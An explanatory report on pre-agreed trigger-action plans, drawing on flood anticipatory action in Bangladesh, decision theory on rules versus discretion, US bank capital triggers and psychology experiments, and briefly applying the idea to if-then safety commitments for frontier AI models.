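# Pre-agreed triggers for turning AI warnings into defensive action

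## What is a trigger-action plan, and why decide before the warning comes?

A trigger-action plan sets out in advance which protective action to take in response to a specific observation. For example, a river authority might decide in the dry season that it will evacuate low-lying villages the same day if the forecast for a certain gauge passes a certain height. Emergency managers use such plans for evacuations, pandemic restrictions, reservoir releases and disaster aid. AI developers and some governments have adopted them for a newer hazard, which is that an AI model might turn out to have dangerous capabilities.

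The plans exist because warnings often arrive in time and nobody acts on them. Aid workers most often cite Somalia in 2011. Between August 2010 and July 2011, two famine-monitoring services issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donor governments (Bailey, 2012, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*). Funding stayed flat throughout. Tens of thousands of people, most of them children, had died by the time the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Within a month of the declaration, donors' total contributions rose from $309 million to $625 million.

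Somalia was unusual in that the armed group al-Shabaab held the famine area, and American counter-terrorism law exposed aid workers to prosecution if supplies reached the group. No forecast threshold would have removed that obstacle. But Bailey found the same delay that year in Ethiopia and Kenya, and in Niger in 2005. The problem also occurs where politics plays little part. In 2008–2009, emergency responders in England and Wales received trial alerts for extreme rainfall, and 86% called the alerts useful but only 59% did anything in response. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, attributed this gap to organisations not having settled who should act on a warning.

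Better forecasts alone have not closed the gap between warning and action. In *The Long Road to Acting Ahead*, Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues (2026) review three decades of warning systems and blame persistent weaknesses in communication, local capacity, financing and political will. Humanitarian agencies have responded with *anticipatory action*, which is aid they release before a disaster, when a forecast meets a trigger they agreed on earlier. In 2024 these schemes paid out $111 million from $248 million of pre-agreed money and reached 17 million people, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute.

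### The parts of a plan

A flood plan for the Jamuna River in Bangladesh has nearly every part a trigger-action plan can have. UN agencies and the Bangladesh Red Crescent drew it up as a pilot, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020). The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved it on 26 June 2020, early in the monsoon.

Planners begin with an *indicator*, the quantity or event that somebody will watch. On the Jamuna it is the forecast state of the river at one gauging station, Bahadurabad. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the action falls due, and indicator and threshold together make the *trigger*. The Jamuna plan has two triggers:

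- A readiness trigger trips when a ten-day forecast gives a better than even chance that the flow, over three days, will pass 100,000 cubic metres per second. The river reaches that flow about one year in five.
- An activation trigger trips when the national flood centre's five-day model predicts water 0.85 metres above the government's official danger level.

*Lead time* is the time between when a trigger is met and when the harm would arrive, which here is about ten days for the readiness trigger and about five for the activation trigger. Lead time limits the choice of *action*. Five days is too short to build a drainage canal but long enough to send money to people's phones. At the readiness stage, the agencies were to identify the most vulnerable households in the path of the flood. At activation, 61,500 families were each to receive 4,500 taka, about $53, before the water came. Other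 agencies would hand out animal feed, watertight storage drums and hygiene kits.

A trigger-action plan needs someone to notice when the trigger is met and someone to pay for the response. A Red Crescent team checked the forecasts twice a day and was responsible for alerting everyone else by email and WhatsApp. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had set aside $5.34 million and approved its grant letters beforehand so that it could send them at once. Evacuations and lockdowns similarly depend on an official already having the legal authority to order them.

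The last two parts deal with the plan going wrong. An *escape clause* is a written condition under which the responsible person may skip or change the planned action. *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* (Scott, 2023) describes one in Bangladesh, where the UN resident coordinator, its most senior official in the country, may pause the plan even after the river forecast crosses the threshold. A *stop rule* is the condition, fixed in advance, for ending or reversing the action. The two-stage design on the Jamuna partly serves as one, since the cash is not sent if the five-day forecast fails to confirm the ten-day one. Past data suggested that this would happen often. Only the readiness trigger was met in 30% of cases, both triggers were met in about 40%, and in the rest activation came with no earlier warning. A Red Cross protocol for river floods in northern Cameroon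 has an explicit stop rule, which ends the operation if the conditions that triggered it subside, according to the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC).

The Jamuna plan was eight days old when its readiness trigger was met on 4 July 2020, and confirmation of the money went out within four hours. Activation followed on 11 July, and by 15 July the agencies had distributed all the cash and kits. But according to Scott, roughly 23,000 households received cash from the World Food Programme, while the plan had foreseen 55,500 through that agency. Deciding early made the operation fast but did not ensure that it reached as many households as planned.

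Two years later a severe flash flood struck north-east Bangladesh. The plan covered only river flooding in five districts elsewhere, so it released no money, and agencies with supplies and plans ready were frustrated that they could not use them. The fund did send other money through its ordinary emergency channel. The river plan remained in use despite the criticism and was activated a second time in 2024, according to the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office.

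### How firmly a plan binds

Two plans with the same trigger can leave very different amounts of *discretion*, meaning freedom to decide on the day whether to take the planned action. Plans can be sorted by three strengths of commitment.

Under an *automatic* plan, the action follows without a further decision. Clarke and Dercon (2016) argue for something close to this in *Dull Disasters?*. They propose that governments set simple rules for early action and lock them in by arranging the funding before the disaster, so that governments depend less on what donors choose to give afterwards. Automatic plans also have a financial advantage, because insurers and investors will take on part of the risk only if the contract rests on an objective, measurable trigger (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026, *Managing basis risks effectively*). Start Ready, an aid fund with preset triggers, can therefore buy reinsurance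 against a year in which too many triggers are met.

Under a *presumptive* plan, the action follows unless someone justifies an exception. The Bangladesh scheme comes close to this, because the action goes ahead unless the resident coordinator deliberately stops it. Nearly everyone Scott interviewed liked the arrangement, partly because forecasts are uncertain and partly because governments dislike handing a decision to a model, though one person wanted a purely automatic trigger. The override could let politics back into the decision or make the aid unreliable. Most interviewees thought a protocol could limit this risk by specifying who may override the trigger, in what circumstances, on what information and after consulting whom. Such guidance was still lacking in 2023, and the presumption is worth little if the official who stops the plan doesn't have to give a reason.

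An *advisory* plan sets out what action a signal would suggest but leaves the decision open. The Start Fund, from which Start Ready grew, works roughly this way: a committee of experts looks at each alert and decides whether to release money. The committee can therefore consider threats that have no set measure, such as a coming disease outbreak in Madagascar or a surge of people across the Costa Rican border. Thompson and Gibbins list the drawbacks as slower reactions, less consistent use of information and the ordinary biases of group decisions.

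The precision of a trigger doesn't determine how strongly a plan commits people to act. Aid workers often sort triggers by their inputs. A blog post from IFHV, an institute for humanitarian law at Ruhr University Bochum, distinguishes purely data-driven triggers, "soft" triggers based on people's judgement, and hybrids in which a local panel reviews the data. A plan using any of these triggers can be binding or non-binding.

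### Why settle it beforehand

Four reasons recur in the case for deciding early, and they come mostly from people who do the work. Bailey drew on 30 interviews and an expert workshop. Thompson and Gibbins drew on six interviews and 28 survey responses, which they do not treat as a representative sample. The reasons are therefore best read as a diagnosis that experiments can test.

One is that there may be no time to deliberate. Cyclones often leave two or three days. Thompson and Gibbins picture a window that opens when the forecast becomes confident enough to act on and closes when too little time remains to carry the action out. For some hazards the closing comes before the opening, and then no useful early action exists at all. Planners can create a window by improving the forecast, by accepting a less certain one, or by speeding up the response, and a decision already taken is one of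 the cheaper ways to do the last of these. (How certain a forecast ought to be before anyone acts on it is a calculation in its own right.)

Early action is also hard to justify because someone must pay for it now, from their own budget, to prevent a harm that may never come. If it works, there is no disaster to point to, and Bailey notes how hard it is to prove that an official averted a crisis when critics can always reply that the forecasters overstated it. Television pictures of suffering help raise money, but there are none until the suffering starts. Yet acting early can be much cheaper, even allowing for false alarms. For drought in Wajir, a district of Kenya, one set of estimates put early action at $85 million and a single late emergency response at $257 million, so a donor could act in vain about three times before spending as much as one late response costs. In southern Ethiopia,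 it could do so more than seven times. These are rough estimates for two places, but people can weigh such numbers calmly in a quiet year, before anyone is asking for the money.

Officials also fear blame for a false alarm. A donor official who spends taxpayers' money on a famine that never arrives can be blamed personally, which may end their career, while responsibility for a famine that does arrive is spread over many governments. Yet some false alarms are unavoidable. If forecasts are reliable and the plan calls for action at a 75% chance of disaster, one in four actions taken at that level will prove unnecessary even when the scheme is working as intended. In 1995 the Dutch authorities evacuated about 200,000 people from behind dykes that then held. If a plan was agreed beforehand, officials who act on a false alarm can say they followed a rule that everybody had accepted, knowing it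 would sometimes lead to unnecessary action.

How well this defence works depends on who knew about the rule. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe how farmers in southern Africa planted less before a drought that forecasters expected from the 1998 El Niño. The drought did not come, and the public backlash showed that many people had mistaken a raised probability for a certainty. Practitioners also told Thompson and Gibbins that false alarms reduce trust, even in schemes designed to allow for them.

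Finally, resources take time to release. In 2008 the Red Cross office for West Africa bought relief supplies because of a seasonal rainfall forecast, and when the floods came the supplies were available in about 2 days, compared with about 40 previously. Much of the preparation has to happen before a trigger is met. Agencies in Bangladesh needed lists of recipients, trained staff and chosen suppliers, none of which the UN fund would pay for, and several still told Scott that five days was too short. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore want each procedure to specify the forecast, the action, its cost and who is responsible, with the money held in a standing fund.

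### The same idea applied to AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a few companies build them. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous or useful, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. In an AI trigger-action plan, the evaluation result replaces the river gauge reading.

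*Safeguards* are the measures a developer takes against such dangers. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, block dangerous answers with filters, watch for misuse, guard the model against theft, or hold back its release. Several of these work only while the developer controls the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can no longer restrict the model's use, so any protective action that relies on the developer's control has to come before release.

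Under an *if-then commitment*, specified safeguards will be in place if a model has a specified capability. With floods, the Jamuna passes its threshold about one year in five, and forecasters can check their models against decades of high water. Dangerous AI capabilities have no comparable history, so it is unclear which benefits of deciding early carry over to AI. It is also unclear what happens to a commitment when its trigger is vague, hard to measure or disputed, which is a real possibility when the company that runs the test also bears the burden of acting.

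## When does a fixed rule beat judgement on the day, and where should the threshold lie?

Every trigger-action plan needs a threshold, such as the 0.85 metres above danger level that the planners on the Jamuna chose. If it is too low, people evacuate or spend money for nothing, and if it is too high, the harm occurs before anyone has acted. Meteorologists balance the two errors with the *cost-loss rule*, which can also be used to compare a fixed plan with an official's judgement on the day.

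### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a protective action costs C, which the agency pays whether or not the harm comes. If the harm comes and nobody has acted, it causes a loss L, all of which the action would have prevented. The forecast gives the harm a probability p. Acting costs C for certain, while not acting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, or in other words when

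p > C/L.

If acting costs $1 million (C) and a disaster that action would have prevented costs $20 million (L), the threshold is 5%. If the forecast is 8% on 100 occasions, an agency that acts every time spends $100 million, while one that never acts suffers about eight disasters and loses $160 million. Acting every time is better even though about 92 of the 100 actions are unnecessary. Bailey estimates that a late response to drought in Wajir costs about three times as much as early action, which implies a threshold of about 33% if early action makes the late response unnecessary.

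Few actions prevent the whole loss. If the action prevents only a fraction e of it, the threshold rises to C/(eL). In the example, sandbags that save half of the property would raise the threshold from 5% to 10%. An action that prevents less than a twentieth of the loss is not worth taking even when the disaster is certain. False alarms may also do harm, F, because people trust the next warning less. The threshold then becomes (C + F)/(L + F), which for F = 1 is about 9.5%.

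The calculation applies to each action separately, so a plan with cheap and expensive steps should have more than one threshold. Listing vulnerable households costs far less than sending them money, so a readiness trigger can reasonably use an earlier and less certain forecast than an activation trigger.

All this assumes the probabilities are reliable, meaning that harm follows about 8% of the forecasts that put its probability at 8%. Forecasters need a long record to check this. The rule also minimises only the average cost, so an agency that could not survive a single loss of 20 might sensibly act at a probability below 5%.

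### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

Waiting usually improves the forecast, but it also uses up lead time. Suppose the forecast is 8% today and will be either 0% or 16% tomorrow, with equal probability. If the action works just as well tomorrow, the agency should wait, because it will then have to act only half the time, which halves the average cost.

But suppose that acting tomorrow would avert only half of the loss. If the forecast goes to 16%, the agency pays 1 for the action and still expects to lose 1.6, which is 16% of the remaining 10. The agency faces this total of 2.6 half the time, so waiting costs 1.3 on average. Acting today costs 1, so the agency should act today. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the late action averts more than about 69% of the loss.

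Planners can estimate the benefit and risk of waiting beforehand, from how much past forecasts improved over a day and how long the action takes. An official who first considers whether to wait when the warning arrives has less time to decide, and may prefer to wait simply because it postpones the decision.

### An official with a bias and better information

So far we have assumed that the official wants what the public wants. Suppose instead that the official feels the whole cost of acting but only half of the loss, perhaps because other agencies would share the blame for a disaster. For this official L is 10, so the official acts only when the probability reaches 10%. The official would not act on a warning at 8%, which leaves the public with an expected loss of 1.6, when acting would have cost 1. A fixed rule to act at 5% or above would save 0.6 on every such warning.

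However, the official may know something the forecast leaves out, such as the spare room in an upstream reservoir. Suppose that half of the 8% warnings carry no risk, the other half carry a 16% risk, and only the official can tell which is which. The official ignores the harmless warnings and acts on the others, just as an unbiased person with the same knowledge would. Discretion now costs 0.5 per warning on average, compared with 1 for the rule, which requires action every time.

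The table gives the average cost of discretion per 8% warning for different amounts of bias and private knowledge. The fixed rule costs 1.0 in every case.

| What the official can tell about an 8% warning | Official counts the whole loss | Official counts half | Official counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whether the risk is really 4% or 12% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
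| Whether the risk is really 0% or 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Bias does harm only when it is large enough to change a decision. An official who counts only a quarter of the loss acts only at 20%, ignoring even the 16% warnings and wasting the better information. Private information is likewise useful only if it shows that some of the warnings fall below the 5% line. Telling 7% from 9% would not help, because both are above it. Rules therefore work better than judgement when the bias is large and the private information is poor. The hard cases arise when one party has both a strong bias and excellent information, as an AI developer may when it tests its own model and would suffer from declaring a threshold crossed.

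### Why a good plan can look wrong on the day

An official can also abandon a good plan without any bias. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will never build them. People can see that it will change its mind once there are houses to protect, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. The government did what was best at each point, yet society would have been better off if it had been unable to change its mind.

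In their two-period model, a policymaker in the second period takes what people did in the first as given. But people based their first-period behaviour partly on the policy they expected in the second. The best plan accounts for this influence, which a policymaker who decides afresh each period ignores. The two approaches give the same answer only if expectations don't affect behaviour or if the effect doesn't matter to society.

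This argument applies only when people look ahead. Kydland and Prescott contrast this situation with a "game against nature". A river, for example, rises to the same height whether or not a plan exists. If nobody changes their behaviour in expectation of the response, the case for a fixed rule has to rest on bias, speed or the need to arrange money early. Banks do look ahead, and one that expects leniency can take more risk. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* includes bank regulation among its three main examples of the problem.

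Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. A rule can still call for different responses in different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* counts any plan that sets those responses in advance as a rule, which includes trigger-action plans.

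### How much freedom to leave

The worked example compared a rigid rule with complete discretion, but many arrangements lie between them. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, looked for the best one in a model of a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. Beforehand, she values her choices at θU(c) + W(k), where c is what she spends, k is what she saves, and U and W measure the satisfaction each brings. θ measures how badly she will need the money when she chooses, which only she will learn. When the time comes, she values the same choices at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 and a smaller β means a stronger temptation. The official who counts half of the loss resembles a saver with β = ½.

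Suppose her need can be either low or high. If the temptation is mild, she can have a menu with the ideal choice for each level of need, and she will pick the right one herself. If β is below the ratio of the low need to the high need, the best arrangement makes her save the same amount whatever her need. In general, flexibility is worth less as the disagreement between her earlier and later selves grows relative to the spread of her private information, the same pattern as in the table.

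When the need to spend can take any value in a range, Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how the needs are distributed, no other rule is needed, and the saver can choose freely above the minimum. The minimum constrains her exactly when she reports the most urgent need to spend. They apply the same reasoning to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, where the equivalent rule is a spending cap.

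A disaster plan could copy this design by requiring a minimum protective step once the trigger is met and leaving officials free to do more. The analogy is loose because the model is about how much to save, while many protective actions are all or nothing. Still, it suggests that planners should often ask which part of the response to make compulsory.

The model also gives a reason for escape clauses. If an outsider could verify the saver's need, the rule could depend on it, and temptation would do no damage. In the flood example, a plan might require action on every 8% warning unless a public gauge shows that the reservoir has room. If the gauge reveals everything the official knows, the plan costs 0.5 per warning without anyone having to trust the official.

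*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the original paper's results. The original paper found that, with two levels of need, the best arrangement never has to waste resources to keep the person honest. Ambrus and Egorov showed that it sometimes does, and that even with a continuous range of needs the waste can fall on the people whose need is greatest. In a trigger-action plan, the counterpart of this waste would be an exception made deliberately burdensome to use, for instance by requiring the official to publish a detailed justification.

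### Plans that expect to change

For slow hazards such as sea-level rise, planners often cannot agree on the probabilities, so they have no p to compare with C/L. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* for this situation and illustrated the method with water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners first identify the conditions under which each possible measure would stop meeting its objectives, called its tipping point. They then map the sequences in which one measure could replace another. They monitor quantities called *signposts* to see which way conditions are moving, and switch to another measure when a signpost reaches its trigger value.

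The trigger has to come well before the tipping point. Suppose a dyke can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. Work must start when the rise reaches 35 centimetres. If the rate doubles to two centimetres a year, the trigger has to drop to 20 centimetres, so planners must watch the rate as well as the level.

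This approach handles ignorance better than a single fixed threshold because the plan is designed to change and keeps later options open. It protects less well against bias. When a signpost prompts a choice among several pathways, officials who dislike the expensive one can still argue for another, and the argument could last years while the lead time runs out.

### A legal trigger for weak banks

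American banking law contains a trigger-action plan that has applied to hundreds of failing banks. Regulators drew criticism during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s for acting too late against failing institutions. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which ties compulsory steps to a bank's capital, meaning the bank's own funds that absorb losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Delay can therefore be costly for the fund of that insurer, a government agency called the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

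The law has five capital categories. In the version in force during the 2008 crisis, a bank was undercapitalised if its total capital fell below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and it then had to produce a plan to restore its capital. Below 6% it was significantly undercapitalised and faced harsher measures. If its tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, fell to 2% of total assets, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days. Much as the theory recommends, this was a default with strict conditions for exceptions. Regulators could do something else only if both the bank's main regulator and the FDIC agreed and documented why the alternative would cost the insurance fund less in the long run.

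For its first fifteen years the plan had an easy time, and no bank at all failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Then came the financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below one of the thresholds. By the end of that period:

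- 270 had failed, and every one of them caused a loss to the insurance fund.
- 223 were still open but remained undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks.
- 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund.
- 30 were open and free of both problems.

Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold. Failed banks that had gone through the process had a median loss of 27.7% of assets, compared with 29.1% for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

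These figures cover only failed banks, so they can't measure how the threshold affected banks that never came near it. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid triggering compulsory action, which is the kind of effect on expectations that Kydland and Prescott had in mind. Regulators also valued the 90-day deadline because it gave state officials backing to close a bank when they were under pressure to wait, and because advance notice brought higher bids from buyers. But once a bank was in trouble, the trigger usually came too late to prevent a large loss.

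The main fault was using capital as the indicator. Loans can go bad well before the losses show up in a bank's capital, and GAO had already called capital a lagging indicator in 2007. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the 270 banks that went through the process, 40% skipped the first threshold and entered at one of the two lower levels, so the milder steps had no chance to work on them.

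An earlier signal appeared in 2006, when bad loans at banks that would later fail began to diverge from those at healthy banks. GAO built a statistical model from capital, earnings, bad loans, liquid assets and unstable funding. For early 2008, the model estimated an average failure risk over the next year of about 20% for banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. Under the cost-loss rule, earlier intervention at a bank with a 20% risk would have made sense if it cost less than a fifth of the loss it averted. But these averages don't show how many banks a given threshold would misclassify, and GAO warned that needless intervention in healthy banks could also be expensive.

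Regulators had noticed the trouble. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% were on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But the law required action only on a later indicator, capital, and left the response to the watch list to regulators, who used their discretion unevenly. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action outside the capital rules until their last 180 days, compared with about 22% among later failures.

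### Later evidence on the bank trigger

In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) compared the actual closure dates of 433 banks with the dates on which regulators would have closed them under stricter accounting for bad assets. According to Florida Atlantic University, the banks crossed the 2% line on these alternative measures 12 to 18 months before they closed, and the delay could have cost the FDIC as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of its estimated closure costs. This upper estimate is based on a hypothetical closure policy.

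A natural experiment provides stronger evidence. Some American banks alternate between federal examiners and state examiners, who tend to be more lenient. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the fact that chance partly determined which kind a bank had when the 2008 crisis began. Banks with the stricter supervisor were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average chance was 3.4%. Those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. What happened to similar banks therefore depended on who exercised the discretion. But strictly supervised banks also lent less during the crisis, and Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency may be worthwhile. In the cost-loss rule, C includes this lost lending to businesses and households.

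After its 2011 review, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. Regulators considered such triggers but added none, according to GAO's preliminary review of the 2023 bank failures, also titled *Bank Regulation*. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO, and both collapsed in March 2023. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO reported that supervisors had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at comparable banks. The Federal Reserve, its supervisor, began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's internal procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving from a warning to an enforcement action.

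GAO asked Congress to consider triggers tied to risks such as interest-rate exposure, concentrated assets and poor management. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its criteria for escalation. A separate rule on early intervention, which Congress had required after the 2008 crisis, was also unfinished when GAO published a follow-up, also titled *Bank Supervision* (2024), in November 2024. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited their reviews of past conduct. Regulators still use the capital trigger. *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve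 applied it in July 2026 to a small bank that had already faced two other enforcement actions since 2023.

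## Do if-then plans work when they are tested in experiments?

The history of the bank trigger cannot show what regulators would have done without it, because every bank came under the same law. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who has a plan. Psychologists have run hundreds of such tests on individuals and a few on small groups. Researchers have also run randomised trials of anticipatory action, but these test something slightly different.

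### Individuals who plan ahead

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal, such as "I want to take my medicine every day", from an *implementation intention*, which ties a response to a situation: "If I sit down to breakfast, I will take my medicine." In his theory, forming the plan makes the situation easier to notice and links it to the response in memory, so the person can start acting almost automatically, even when busy with something else.

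In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

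Later evidence points to a smaller effect. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. An online reference article, The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, gives the overall average as 0.36 and the figure for behaviour as 0.27. Researchers are more likely to publish successful tests than failures, which inflates such averages. One statistical correction for this left the overall figure almost unchanged at 0.35, but another cut it to 0.15. At 0.15, the average person with a plan does better than only about 56% of people without one.

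The effect was larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed it, and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal. A disaster agency can easily write an if-then plan and hold drills, but motivating people is harder. The official in the earlier example, who felt only half of the loss from a flood, needs a plan more than an unbiased colleague does, but these results suggest that just making one would help that official less.

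The Behavioral Scientist describes two field studies with very different results. At a rural English medical practice, researchers asked some women to write down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening appointment. Of these, 92% attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others. But the study had only 114 women, and nearly all of them already wanted to go. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, researchers studied 287,228 registered Democrats and had callers ask some of them to plan their trip to the polls. Turnout was 43.8% among those on the call list and 42.9% among those assigned no call. Many people on the list never picked up the phone. For those who did, the call was also a reminder, so even this small gain may not come from the planning.

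Much of the benefit of if-then plans to individuals probably comes from helping them remember to act and notice the right moment. Forgetting and missing the moment are minor problems for an agency like the one on the Jamuna, where a team checked the forecast twice a day. Helping one person remember does little when the agency lacks money or authority, or when an official would rather wait.

### Groups with a failing project

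Experiments on groups are closer to how a government committee or company board makes decisions. Groups that have put money into a project often spend more on it after bad news, partly to avoid admitting a mistake. *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) tested whether an if-then plan could prevent this.

In the first experiment, 39 groups of three students played a city council committee funding a kindergarten. Each group made three spending decisions. The students read four points in the project's favour before the first decision, two for and two against before the second, and one for and three against before the third, including oil contamination in the sandbox.

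Every group set itself the goal of making the best possible decision and learned the same strategy, which was to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions. The groups differed only in how they worded the strategy. Some wrote it down as something they wanted to do, while the others wrote that they would do it "if we are about to make an investment decision".

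Both sets of groups spent similar shares of their budget in the first round. As the news got worse, the groups with the if-then wording cut their spending. The other groups kept their spending high and finished well above the minimum needed to continue the project as planned. All the groups had chosen the strategy beforehand, so the difference came from tying the strategy to a particular moment.

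The second experiment, with 46 groups, gave weaker support for if-then plans. Groups with an if-then plan held their spending steady across the three rounds, while groups with only a goal or no goal increased theirs. In the last round, the groups with a plan spent less than those with no goal, but the difference between them and the goal-only groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.081). The goal-only groups had also never heard of the neutral-observer strategy, so this comparison mixes the effect of the strategy with the effect of the if-then form.

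These were small experiments, with about 20 groups in each condition in the first and about 15 in the second. The students had no money or reputation at stake, and they carried out their plan in the same session in which they made it. They also could not miss the trigger, since they knew when they were about to decide. (Other laboratory games test what groups do when nobody knows where a threshold lies.)

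The plan was also advisory. It guided how the groups thought about the decision but left them to choose how much to spend. No group in either experiment cut its spending below half of the budget, so the plans restrained spending without ending a project. Wieber and colleagues consider this reasonable, because nothing in the scenario showed that the kindergarten was bound to fail. Still, a plan that requires an organisation to stop something altogether goes further than anything these groups did.

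### Cash before or after a flood

Trials of anticipatory action give people real money in actual disasters. The early evaluations mostly compared families who received help before a disaster with families who received none. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied the $53 payments made to families along the Jamuna in 2020, which arrived five days before the flood peaked. Recipients lost fewer assets and were better off during the flood and three months later. Near the peak, receiving the money even one day earlier helped.

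But cash helps poor families at most times of year. *The evidence base on Anticipatory Action* (Weingärtner, Pforr and Wilkinson, 2020) reviewed 25 studies and evaluations and concluded that acting early could be better than doing nothing, but that it was less clear whether it was better than acting at another time.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in two countries where all participating households in a country received the same sum and only the payment date varied. In Nepal in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 138 villages to early or late payment of $115 per household, about 80% of the cost of a month's basic food. The late group was paid about six weeks after the flood peaked. In Bangladesh in 2024, households in 300 villages each received $41, or 39% of the cost of a month's basic food. The early group was paid two days before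 the peak, the late group about a month after it, and a third group waited two months.

While the other households were still waiting, the early households ate better. Across the two countries, they scored 2.4% higher on an index of how often people eat different kinds of food, weighted by nutritional value. They also scored 6.8% lower on an index of measures people take when food runs short. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.10 standard deviations lower, and satisfaction with life was 0.18 standard deviations higher. In Bangladesh, they had borrowed 17% less and saved 37% more.

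The late groups caught up within weeks of receiving their money. By the last survey, eight months after the flood in Nepal and three months after it in Bangladesh, almost no difference remained. Six weeks after their payment, the early households in Bangladesh still had better food security than a third group that had received nothing yet. This suggests that the gap closed because the late groups caught up, not because the early households' benefit wore off. The early households had therefore gained some weeks of better food without being worse off later.

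Christian and colleagues call this an overall gain. In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both*, a review for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, Alex Humphrey and Jon Kurtz (2026) agree that the households helped early gave nothing up, but think the total gain may have been modest.

The trial may understate the benefit of early aid in practice. All the households were chosen and warned before the flood, so the late groups got their money faster than flood victims usually do. Cash from the World Food Programme often takes two or three months to arrive after a flood. In Nepal, even the early payments began two days after the flood's peak, so the trial there compared fast relief with slow relief. But because both groups were chosen in the same way, the trial doesn't account for the money that goes to families the flood never reaches when aid relies on forecasts.

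The results were different in north-east Nigeria, where families received much more money, and much earlier. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) evaluates one-off payments to farming households there, and the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) summarises the results. The committee, an aid organisation, gave about $400 to each of 1,450 households in 2022. A randomly chosen half received the money in late July, when river levels and rainfall crossed preset thresholds. The other half received it in November, after the flood.

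The early group took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food and moving the family to safety. They also invested more in farm equipment and livestock, and were less likely to skip meals, borrow money, or sell assets to get by. But they did not have better food security, spend more on other goods or report greater wellbeing than the late group.

The timing of the survey helps explain this. According to the committee's project page, *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the long flood season and access problems delayed the second payment by about two months. The researchers interviewed everyone in December, when the late group had held its money for about a month and the early group for more than four. By then, about 94% of households in both groups had an acceptable diet, which left little room for a difference to appear. Nobody measured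 how the late group ate between August and October, when early cash probably mattered most.

### Cash before a harsh winter or a drought

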